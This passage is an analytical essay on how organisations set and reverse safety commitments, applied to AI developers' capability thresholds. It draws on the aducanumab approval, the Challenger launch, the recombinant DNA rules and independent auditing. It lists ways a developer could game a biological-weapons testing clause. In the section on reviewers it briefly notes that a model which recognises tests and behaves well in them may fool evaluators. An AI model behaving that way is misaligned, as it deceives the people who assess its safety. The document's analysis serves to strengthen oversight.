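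Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, accept that researchers rarely follow plans perfectly and provide a template for reporting what changed. *Psychological Science* now requires authors to report any departures from their plans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. Someone who reverses a commitment could keep a similar record of the original criterion, the new one, the reason for the change and its date, whether anyone had seen the results by then, and the verdict under both criteria.

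Rubin (2025), in *Synthese*, doubts that this achieves much. If researchers may depart from a plan whenever they find a good reason in the data, nobody can say what they would have done with different data, so their true rate of false positives is as unknown as it would be without a plan. On this view, a preregistered plan that allows such departures does not make the severity of a test more transparent.

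Rubin seems right about the error rate, but the plan still lets a reader see whether the departure mattered. If the model is below the threshold under both the old and new criteria, the reader need not settle whether the change was justified. If it is below only under the new one, the reader knows the whole case depends on the change and can examine whether it was justified. Without a plan, the developer could present the new criterion as the one it had always intended to use.

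### Aducanumab

Aducanumab shows how hard it can be to tell new evidence from selection, even when much has been written down in advance. The drug is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen and its partner Eisai tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The main outcome was decline over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

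The companies had set a futility rule in advance. About halfway through, statisticians would estimate each trial's chance of succeeding if it continued, and the companies would consider stopping if the chances were below 20%. The statisticians pooled the results so far, assuming the drug would work about equally well in both trials. The estimated chances were below 20%, and the companies stopped both trials in March 2019.

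In October 2019 Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. The halfway analysis had covered the 1,748 patients with time to finish by December 2018. By the time the trials stopped, 2,066 patients had had time to finish. With the added data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the scale. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo.

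It would have been wrong to dismiss Biogen's reversal just because the trials had already "failed". Part of the company's case was new evidence. Investigators had collected the extra results before anyone knew the trials would stop, from patients enrolled under the original plan. The main outcome was the one the companies had declared at the start. Overriding a futility rule does not make a false success more likely than in a trial without one, since the rule can only end a trial early for failing. It was also fair to question the pooling, because the trials had turned out to disagree.

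The selection came in deciding which trial to believe. If a drug does nothing, a trial like these has about a 2.5% chance of favouring it significantly by luck. The chance that both of two independent trials do so is

0.025² = 1 in 1,600,

while the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 20. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually expects two successful trials, though it can accept one with supporting evidence. By treating EMERGE as the informative trial and ENGAGE as the one that needed explaining, Biogen moved a long way towards the weaker standard.

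Biogen attributed the disagreement between the trials to a 2017 protocol change that let patients with a particular gene take the full dose. EMERGE had recruited later, so more of its patients benefited. The change and its date were on record, but Biogen had not predicted that the change would make the trials disagree, and looked for an explanation after learning which trial had failed. It then pointed to patients in ENGAGE who had received the full dose many times and seemed to have done better. Patients who can keep taking a high dose may differ from those who cannot, so this comparison loses much of the protection that random assignment gives.

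In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE, on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether it was reasonable, given the other data, to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's reviewers had also disagreed, and the statistical reviewer opposed approval.

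The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on a different ground, the drug's removal of amyloid in both trials. It used a procedure called accelerated approval, which accepts a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients and requires a further trial to confirm the benefit. But at the advisers' meeting, an FDA official had said that the agency was not using amyloid in that way. Three advisers resigned. The FDA may have been right about amyloid, and it had legal authority to use the procedure. Even so, it had adopted a new criterion after the evidence under the old one had failed to persuade its advisers, and a fixed list of criteria is meant to prevent such a change.

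Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirming trial, and said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Few patients had taken the drug, partly because Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. The withdrawal did not settle whether aducanumab works. A similar antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a later trial whose main outcome was fixed in advance, so it is more plausible that aducanumab had some effect. Biogen may have been right to reverse its decision even if it lacked the evidence to show it.

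The companies had set a rule for when to stop, but not for what would justify reversing the stop. They could have written in advance that if the two trials disagreed, they would run a third and follow its result, or that a difference in dose would count as an explanation only if lower doses had shown smaller effects within each trial. Doing so would have left much less to argue about in 2020, although it would not have shown whether the drug worked.

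### Good reasons that nobody listed

Nobody can list every good reason in advance. If only listed reasons count, Schelling's smoker has to give up the harmless tobacco even though avoiding it does him no good. But if any reason will do, the list doesn't restrict him.

An unlisted reason can instead be accepted under stricter conditions, such as stronger evidence, a review by someone else, or a delay. The stricter conditions make sense because nobody considered the reason while the pressure was still distant, as they did with the listed ones, but only once it had become useful.

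A delay helps if something will change while the decider waits. A craving for a cigarette may pass in an hour, but commercial pressure to release a model will probably be as strong after two months, and perhaps stronger if a rival has launched by then. The delay gives a developer time for other people to repeat the new test or find a flaw in the argument, so it is of little use unless someone has the access to do that and is responsible for doing it.

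Some good reasons require immediate action. The crew should not spend a night considering a report of fire. Similarly, a developer might have a restricted model that could help hospitals close a security hole attackers are already using. A commitment can provide for emergencies by allowing a narrow release, such as two weeks of access for a few named organisations, and requiring the ordinary process for anything more. The restriction then resumes automatically unless someone justifies lifting it, which helps keep an emergency exception from becoming permanent.

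Each time the organisation uses the route for unlisted reasons, it should decide whether to add the reason to its list. If it keeps using the route, either its list was poor or it has found an easy way to avoid its commitments. Comparing the reasons it gave should help to show which.

### A sample clause and how a developer could game it

A clause for a biological-weapons threshold might read:

> 1. Once a model reaches the biological threshold, the company will keep it restricted until the safety panel confirms (a) or (b).
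>
> (a) At least 30 novices have each spent four weeks attempting the harmless laboratory task in the schedule, with help from a version of the model that does not refuse, and none has completed it.
>
> (b) The model reached the threshold on questions it had seen in training, and it scores below the threshold on new questions of equal difficulty that an outside auditor wrote.
>
> 2. The company will register every test before starting it and publish the result, even if it abandons the test.
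>
> 3. The company may rely on any other reason only if the panel agrees and 60 days have passed since the company gave the panel that reason in writing.
>
> 4. Changes to this clause do not apply to models already in training.

The number of novices affects how likely the test is to miss a dangerous model. Suppose the model would enable one novice in ten to complete the task. With 10 novices, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all of them fail and the model looks harmless. With 30, the chance is about 4%. A developer could therefore weaken finding (a) considerably by arguing that laboratory space is expensive and 10 novices are enough.

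The company could also choose the wrong task, since failing a task that is harder than making the weapon doesn't show whether someone could make the weapon. A company that wants a clearance has a reason to put a very hard task in the schedule, and it can describe this as rigorous. Someone with relevant expertise has to confirm, before any model takes the test, that the task is no harder than making the weapon. The company could also recruit novices who don't much care whether they succeed, so the clause should probably require that they be paid for success.

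A company could also get a dangerous model through by repeating the test. If the model has a 4% chance of passing each attempt, it has about an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. Paragraph 2 would reveal the repeats but does not forbid them, and the company might describe the first four attempts as pilots. The clause would be better if it made the first full test count and required a stated reason for any later one.

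The company could look for finding (b) only when it dislikes a result, and training data contain so much text that it could probably find traces of some test questions whenever it looked. The auditor should therefore check every model's training data for such traces, including when the company is happy with the test result. "Equal difficulty" also needs a measurement, such as the scores of the same group of biologists on both sets of questions.

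Paragraph 4 depends on what counts as a model. A developer could train a restricted model a little further, give it a new name, and say that training began after the clause changed. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover any model built from a restricted one.

The 60 days in paragraph 3 may add no delay if the company can start the period early. It could give the panel a vague reason as soon as training ends, prepare the launch as usual, and supply the evidence in the final week. The period should start only when the panel accepts that the evidence is complete, and the panel must be willing to send back an incomplete case while the company waits to launch.

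## Setting how much evidence a reversal needs

People who propose an evidence threshold usually mean that reversing a commitment should take stronger evidence than making the same decision without one. This requirement needs an argument, because a promise about a model does not make the model more dangerous.

The argument is that whoever makes the reversal may be under pressure, and so may read the evidence too generously. Take again the invented case in which 30% of a developer's models are safe, and wrongly proceeding does three times as much harm as needless delay. Suppose each test passes 90% of safe models and a share f of unsafe ones, and the tests err independently. If a model must pass n tests, the average loss is

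0.3 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 2.1 × fⁿ.

The first term is the harm from withholding safe models, and the second is the harm from releasing unsafe ones. When f is 10%, the loss is 0.240 with one test, 0.078 with two and 0.083 with three, so the developer should require two. A third test would hold back more safe models and catch hardly any more unsafe ones. When pressure raises f to 50%, the loss is lowest with six or seven tests.

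Requiring more tests helps only if their errors are independent. If everyone reading the results wants the launch to go ahead, they may misread all seven tests in the same way, and the seventh adds almost no evidence. The higher threshold would also block many safe models, since only 48% of them would pass all seven tests.

### Grit and stubbornness

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, defend a policy of this kind for people pursuing difficult long-term goals. They point out that people often give up because they stop believing they will succeed, rather than because something easier tempts them. A graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected has real evidence that she may fail, but it is seldom conclusive. Morton and Paul think reasonable people can differ over how compelling such evidence must be before they change their minds. Within the range the evidence allows, practical considerations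 can help determine where a person sets that threshold.

Committing to a goal is one such consideration. A student who is still choosing a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not be enough to make her quit, because someone who loses heart at every setback will never finish anything hard. She still takes the exam result into account, unlike Holton's resolute person, who avoids reconsidering. She changes how she studies, keeps track of later results, and sharply lowers her estimate of her chances if enough of those results are bad.

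Morton and Paul answer the objection that a higher threshold permits stubbornness by arguing that a commitment does not change the weight of evidence the person already had. If an adult has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes and never succeeded, resolving to become a world-class runner does not make it reasonable to expect to become one. Also, no acceptable policy sets the threshold so high that a person can keep resisting compelling evidence.

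Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, argues that the first of these replies has an awkward consequence. If committing raises the threshold only for evidence the person has not yet considered, then someone who investigated little beforehand has more room to hold out than someone who investigated thoroughly. Marušić also compares the student with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. Both have committed themselves, but only the student seems reasonable. According to Marušić, this is because her efforts affect whether she succeeds, while the gambler's do not affect the machine's result.

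Both points apply to safety commitments. A developer can decide whether to keep its promise, but not whether a model would help someone build a weapon. On the latter question it is in the gambler's position, and its commitment does not justify discounting evidence. If the people who wrote a capability threshold barely considered some kind of evidence, they have given their successors little reason to resist it.

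Developers are also committed to building and selling models, and grit about that goal would make them slow to accept bad news about safety. Morton and Paul partly address this problem by suggesting that people for whom failure would be catastrophic should stay highly sensitive to signs of it. Their example is a low-income student who persists with a course he is failing. He could lose his funding and have to leave college, whereas a richer student could absorb the bad grade.

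Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, objects to what this implies for people with a record of weak will, such as those with addictions. Radoilska argues that they need more resilience than other people, even though their past failures seem to make persistence unreasonable. They typically rationalise their lapses and give too much weight to evidence that they will fail. Similarly, an organisation's having broken one commitment is a poor reason to make its next one easier to break.

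Most of these problems shrink if the decider applies the higher threshold to its actions rather than its beliefs. Morton and Paul discuss a person who believes that a two-storey ladder is sound but acts as though it might not be, because a fall would do so much harm. They do not think this explains grit, since someone who perseveres while privately expecting to fail is risking a lot on a claim they doubt. But it suits a safety commitment well. A developer can estimate that a model has an 80% chance of being safe and still withhold it because the commitment requires 95%. The developer does not have to convince itself that the model is dangerous, and it can explain the 95% threshold to anyone who asks.

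### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

Setting a threshold also requires deciding who must meet it. The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and it loses if the evidence is lacking. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, the burden shifted from one side to the other during a telephone conference, and the person who gave way did not notice the shift until days later.

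The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and left soot behind it. That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

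Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, records what happened next. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone asked Roger Boisjoly, the engineer most worried about the seals, to quantify his concern, and he said he didn't have the data. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. During the break, its senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call, said the evidence was inconclusive, and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing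 all seven people on board.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not do it. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to him that nobody could have proved that cold seals would fail, because five of them had held on the flight itself. Brian Russell, then a Thiokol programme manager, makes the same complaint in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. The engineers could argue that the cold increased the risk significantly, but they could not show that the joints would fail.

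Everyone agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. That meant waiting for warmer weather if Thiokol had to show that the flight was safe, but launching if it had to show that the flight was unsafe.

The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage was stronger than anyone realised. Managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because anyone who looks afterwards can choose the cutoff for "cold". The side with the burden of proof has the stronger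 motive to look for evidence, so if Marshall had needed to show that cold launches were safe, it might have made this comparison.

The managers had some grounds for their position. Thiokol had found that O-rings still sealed after testers cut large pieces out of them, although those tests were at ordinary temperatures. Two tests at 30°F had also gone well, but in a test device rather than a real joint. Mulloy told the Commission that he was probing a contractor's reasoning, as he always did. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

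Mulloy's objection shows that putting the burden of proof on whoever wants a change works poorly when the two sides disagree about what counts as a change. He thought Thiokol was departing from the existing criteria. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that NASA had qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F, and thought that launching in colder weather was the departure. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. Each could say that the other side needed the stronger evidence. A commitment therefore has to state its default, such as "no launch outside tested conditions", before a particular launch is in dispute.

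The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. According to The Public's Radio, Thiokol's $800 million contract was due for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty for any delay the boosters caused. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the engineers' objections, so none of them could ask why the burden of proof had shifted.

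### Retesting until a model passes

A developer that accepts the burden of showing its model is safe can still meet it by repeating a test until the model passes, which was one way around the sample clause. If the test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, five independent tries give a 23% chance of at least one false pass.

Medical statisticians face a related problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. If a treatment works, they want to stop early and give it to everyone, but each look is another chance for luck to resemble success. The looks overlap, because each includes all the earlier data, so five looks at the usual 5% standard produce a false positive about 14% of the time rather than 23%. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that keep the total at 5%. For five equally spaced looks, the result at look k must reach

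z = 2.04 × √(5/k),

where z is the distance between the result and no effect, measured in standard errors. A trial with a single look needs 1.96.

| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Chance of a result this extreme at that look if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

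Investigators need an overwhelming result to stop after a fifth of the data, but planning extra looks raises the standard at the end only slightly above the ordinary one. They must decide on the number of looks beforehand and keep disappointing early data in the calculation. A developer that retests a model until it passes sets no number of tests in advance, drops the failed ones, and judges the passing one as if it had been the only test.

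The boundaries do not apply directly when a developer repairs its safeguards after a failed test, because the next test evaluates a new version. The old result should not count fully against that version, partly because doing so could discourage repairs. Still, each version that remains dangerous could pass by luck, and the developer may not know how many versions it will need. It could allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first test and 1.25% on the second, halving the allowance for each later test, so that the total chance never exceeds 5% however many versions it tests.

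In the laboratory test from the sample clause, a dangerous model let one novice in ten complete the task, and the developer needed every novice to fail. Under the halving rule, the first test would need 36 novices, the second 42 and the third 49, so each retry would add only six or seven. It also seems right that each attempt should be harder to pass than the last, since a developer that keeps failing probably does not yet know how to fix the problem.

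### Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules

A commitment with a high threshold can still give way to good evidence, as the rules on recombinant DNA did in the late 1970s. Once biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another, some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and spread, they might give people cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that banned some experiments and required secure laboratories, weakened bacteria or both for many others.

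Evidence then accumulated that the danger was smaller than feared. The laboratory strain, K-12, survived poorly in the human gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued for strict caution, built an even weaker strain and studied how such bacteria might spread. In 1977 he told the director of the NIH that he no longer thought most work with K-12 was dangerous. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria were less likely to make animal proteins by accident. Nobody at Asilomar could have listed that discovery in advance as a reason to relax the rules.

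The most direct evidence came from Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH, who tried to create the feared hazard. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Injections of some of the DNA preparations did infect mice, though far less efficiently than the virus itself. The team published these findings in March 1979. The NIH had already eased its rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved most experiments with the K-12 strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of containment.

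Critics thought the NIH had gone too far. In *Nature* in 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticised how supporters used a 1977 meeting of experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts. The meeting's widely quoted conclusion was that K-12 could not become an epidemic strain. Participants had also discussed whether K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria, and that question remained more open. Wright also argued that international competition and the prospect of profits helped drive the relaxation.

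These criticisms weaken the case for the first round of easing more than the case for the second. In 1978 the NIH relied heavily on expert judgment about a question narrower than the original worry, and it both funded the research and wrote the rules. But the mouse experiments could have produced evidence against weaker rules, and the researchers ran them under the strictest containment. The NIH also relaxed its rules in stages, so it could have stopped if later results had been worse. Thousands of laboratories have since used these methods for decades without causing a known epidemic. That is much stronger evidence than a pilot's 200 uneventful landings, although nobody had it when the NIH decided to relax the rules.

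### When nobody can show that the risk is low or high

Some AI developers have made the burden of proof explicit. Under a rule-out standard, a developer must treat a model as over a capability threshold unless the developer can show that the model is below it. A developer that doesn't know must therefore be cautious, as NASA was supposed to be. But it may have to keep expensive restrictions for a long time without anyone showing that they are necessary.

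Anthropic reached this position in May 2025. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard required stronger protection against people who might steal a model's weights or use the model to build weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing these safeguards before it had a model that needed them, because it expected one soon. It first applied them to Claude Opus 4, and at the same time released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under the weaker ASL-2 standard.

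Anthropic described the safeguards as "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, it could not rule out that possibility. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon with help from Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. That difference is worrying, but a better written plan may not help a novice who still has to carry it out in a laboratory.

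A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks how treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3 differs from finding that it has. The safeguards are the same, but removing them later would require different evidence. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have to explain what was wrong with that finding before removing the safeguards. Because it had only failed to show that the model was safe, it could remove them once it had the missing evidence, without contradicting its earlier statements. For the same reason, outsiders should not cite the safeguards as proof that the model was dangerous.

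More than nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company to work on its framework. It had put a lot of effort into the question, including a large randomised trial. The company had also been unable to make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky calls the gap between these two cases the "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it as models improve.

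This undermines an assumption behind the early if-then commitments. Karnofsky had imagined a line that a developer would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks that no such line exists. A developer that paused as soon as it could no longer show safety would have little evidence to convince anyone else, and might seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky had a stake in this conclusion, since he was defending a looser policy at his own company. But the slow progress with Opus 4 supports his claim that a developer can work hard on the question and still not settle it.

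In the grey zone, the burden of proof decides the outcome almost by itself, so it should depend on what each mistake would cost. If wrongly proceeding does harm C and needless caution does harm D, proceeding is better only when the chance of safety is above

C / (C + D).

With C at 3 and D at 1, this gives the 75% from the earlier example. If the precaution is a filter on dangerous requests that does very little harm, so that D is 0.03, the developer should use it unless it is 99% sure that the model is safe without it. If the precaution is a pause that would do as much harm as a mistaken release, the required confidence falls to 50%. A rule-out standard is therefore easy to defend for safeguards like those Anthropic added in 2025, but harder to defend for a pause of several years, unless the possible harm from proceeding is so large that it outweighs even the harm from the pause.

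A developer also has an incentive to exaggerate D, because it bears most of the commercial cost of waiting while other people bear most of the risk. It may also lower the standard of evidence without admitting that it has shifted the burden of proof. When good measurements are hard to get, it can rule out a danger using less rigorous evidence, such as the staff survey that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6.

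### A fixed floor with discretion above it

If nobody can check whether a decider's reasons are good, a rule can instead limit what the decider may do. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), the economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos worked out when this is best. They considered a person who wants to save but knows that real needs, such as a medical bill, may arise, and that temptation will make spending look more attractive than it should. Nobody else will be able to tell whether need or temptation is behind a request to spend more.

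In a simple version of their model, the person has an income of 1, spends c and saves the rest. When planning ahead, they want to maximise

θ ln c + ln(1 − c),

where θ is how great their need turns out to be. When the time comes, temptation multiplies the second term, the value of saving, by a number β that is less than 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation.

Amador and his co-authors proved that, for many patterns of need, the best rule is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it. The person will overspend a little within the free range, but this is worth accepting because they can also respond to real needs. Very large requests are different. They come from some mixture of serious need and temptation, and since nobody can separate the two, the rule treats them all alike. The floor starts to bind at the need θ* for which

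θ*/β = the average need among all cases at or above θ*.

Suppose that need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and that β is 0.8. Then θ* is 1, and the person must save at least 44% of their income. They choose freely about half the time, and the floor binds otherwise. If β is 0.6, the floor rises to 48% and they choose freely only 14% of the time. If β is 0.5, the best rule leaves no discretion. The floor applies even in genuine emergencies. When β is 0.8 and need is at its greatest, the person would have wanted in advance to save only 40%, but they must still save 44%.

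For a developer, the floor might be safeguards that it may never remove from a model near the biological threshold, whatever its staff come to believe. Above the floor, its staff could decide how much further testing to do or which customers to serve. Nobody would have to judge whether an argument for removing the safeguards was sincere. A developer that expected more commercial pressure would leave its staff less discretion. The go-around rule has the same form, since it leaves pilots free to correct a bad approach until they reach a set height.

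The model assumes that the person knows in advance how strong the temptation will be and how needs will vary, but a developer knows neither with any precision. The model also doesn't allow for the floor being set at the wrong level, as the first recombinant DNA rules turned out to be. A developer would need some way to move the floor, and a demanding evidence threshold is most useful for deciding when to do so.

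Marina Halac and Pierre Yared (2020) extended this line of work to cases where someone can check the decider's reasons, but checking takes resources. They found that if it takes few enough, the best rule lets the decider choose freely up to a limit and go beyond it only after a check confirms the need. Schelling's smoker could then have the harmless tobacco, provided someone competent with nothing to gain from the result had tested it.

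## Having someone independent review the reversal

An independent reviewer adds a second judgment whose errors have different causes from the decider's. In the earlier invented example, a developer under pressure cleared 27 safe models and 35 unsafe ones out of every 100, so a model it had cleared had a 44% chance of being safe. Suppose a reviewer examines every cleared model and agrees with the developer on 80% of the safe ones (21.6 models) and 20% of the unsafe ones (7 models). A model that both clear then has about a 76% chance of being safe (21.6 out of 28.6).

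This reviewer is four times as likely to clear a safe model as an unsafe one. That figure is its likelihood ratio, and it measures how much its agreement is worth:

odds of safety after review = odds before review × likelihood ratio.

Here the odds rise from 27:35 to 108:35, or about 75.5%. This is barely above the 75% needed to justify proceeding when a wrongful release does three times as much harm as a needless delay. Requiring the reviewer's agreement cuts the average loss under pressure from 1.08 to 0.29, but the average loss from never releasing anything is 0.30. A reviewer this good therefore prevents most of the damage from the developer's discretion, but leaves it only slightly better than a fixed ban. The requirement also holds back 5.4 safe models that the developer would have released.

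The gain is smaller if the reviewer relies on the developer's information or shares its interests. Suppose the reviewer now agrees in 90% of safe cases and 60% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 1.5. Its agreement raises the chance of safety from 44% to only 54%, while a refusal lowers it to 16%, as it did with the earlier figures. The more compliant reviewer refuses less often, but its refusals are just as informative, so outsiders should discount its approvals but not its objections.

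Even an honest reviewer with no stake in the result may do worse than its general record suggests. It sees only models that the developer has cleared, so any unsafe models among them have already looked safe to the developer. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them may fool both parties. A reviewer that normally clears 20% of unsafe models might clear 40% of the unsafe models that the developer has cleared, which would halve its ratio to 2 and leave the chance of safety at about 61%. It therefore helps if the reviewer uses different tests rather than rereading the developer's results.

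### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on how payment affects auditors, conducted with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required such plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client.

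The researchers left about half the plants under this system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians did back-checks, repeating the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke. Repeat readings, called back-checks, put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where few of the back-check readings fell. Even if every plant they reported was in violation, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. A pass was therefore at most 1.14 times as likely for a compliant plant as for a violator, a likelihood ratio that gave the regulator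 almost no evidence of compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, they would have cleared about 18% of violators, close to the invented reviewer's 20%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

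The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit, so the plants had a reason to care about an honest report. An AI developer that can overrule its reviewer, or choose another one next time, has less reason to change its behaviour.

Back-checks are also harder to arrange for AI. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would help cause a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "audit" the risk of losing control of AI, because developers rarely make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. Cotra works at METR, which reviews such claims, but wrote in a personal capacity. A second team could still rerun a random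 sample of a developer's tests to check whether the reported scores are accurate. This would catch misreporting, but not a test that measures the wrong thing.

### When being reviewed improves judgment

People who expect a review may think harder or just prepare a better defence. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment rather than whether they reached a particular answer.

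In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder case in different orders. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this effect, but telling them afterward did not. By then they had already interpreted the evidence, as the students in the bargaining experiments had.

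In a 1989 study by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, people who knew the views of the person they would answer to tended to shift towards those views. People who learned that they would have to answer for their opinions only after committing to them became more rigid and spent their effort on justifying them. A developer that announces a reversal and then invites a reviewer should expect to react the same way. If it knows in advance which arguments the reviewer likes, it may offer those arguments even if they didn't convince it.

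It also matters whether the audience asks about the decision process or the outcome. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) had people decide how to divide money between two products, then told them their first choice was doing badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made the next decision put less additional money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. For a developer, this favours asking "How did you look for evidence against release?" before anyone knows whether the release went well.

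More effort does not correct every error. In another experiment, Tetlock and Boettger found that people who had to justify their predictions of students' grades gave more weight to irrelevant details about the students, perhaps to show that they had considered everything. These were mostly short experiments with students, so they are better evidence about timing and incentives than about how large the effects would be in a company. But the advice is easy to follow. The people assessing a model can know from the start that someone will question them, and the reviewer can avoid telling them which answer it expects.

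### Letting the reviewer see the results first

Medical trials can go further and keep the results from the interested party altogether. A data monitoring committee is a small group, usually doctors and at least one statistician, that reviews a trial's results while it is still running. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends that the members have no serious conflicts of interest and that a written charter set out their procedures, ideally before the trial starts. A statistician independent of the company prepares the treatment comparisons. Company staff can attend an open session about recruitment and data quality, but leave before the committee discusses how patients on each treatment are doing.

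The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why independent review can matter. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and they had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. The trial's monitoring board saw deaths accumulating among patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, and in April 1989 the investigators stopped giving both. Debra Echt and colleagues (1991) reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The doctors running the trial could not explain away the early deaths as they happened, because they did not know which patients were on which treatment.

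The company usually appoints the committee and pays its members, as the Gujarat plants paid their auditors. The resulting conflict of interest is limited because the charter fixes much of what the committee will look at, payment does not depend on its recommendation, and members have careers elsewhere. The committee normally only makes recommendations, but these have some force because a company that ignores a warning that patients are dying will have to explain itself to regulators.

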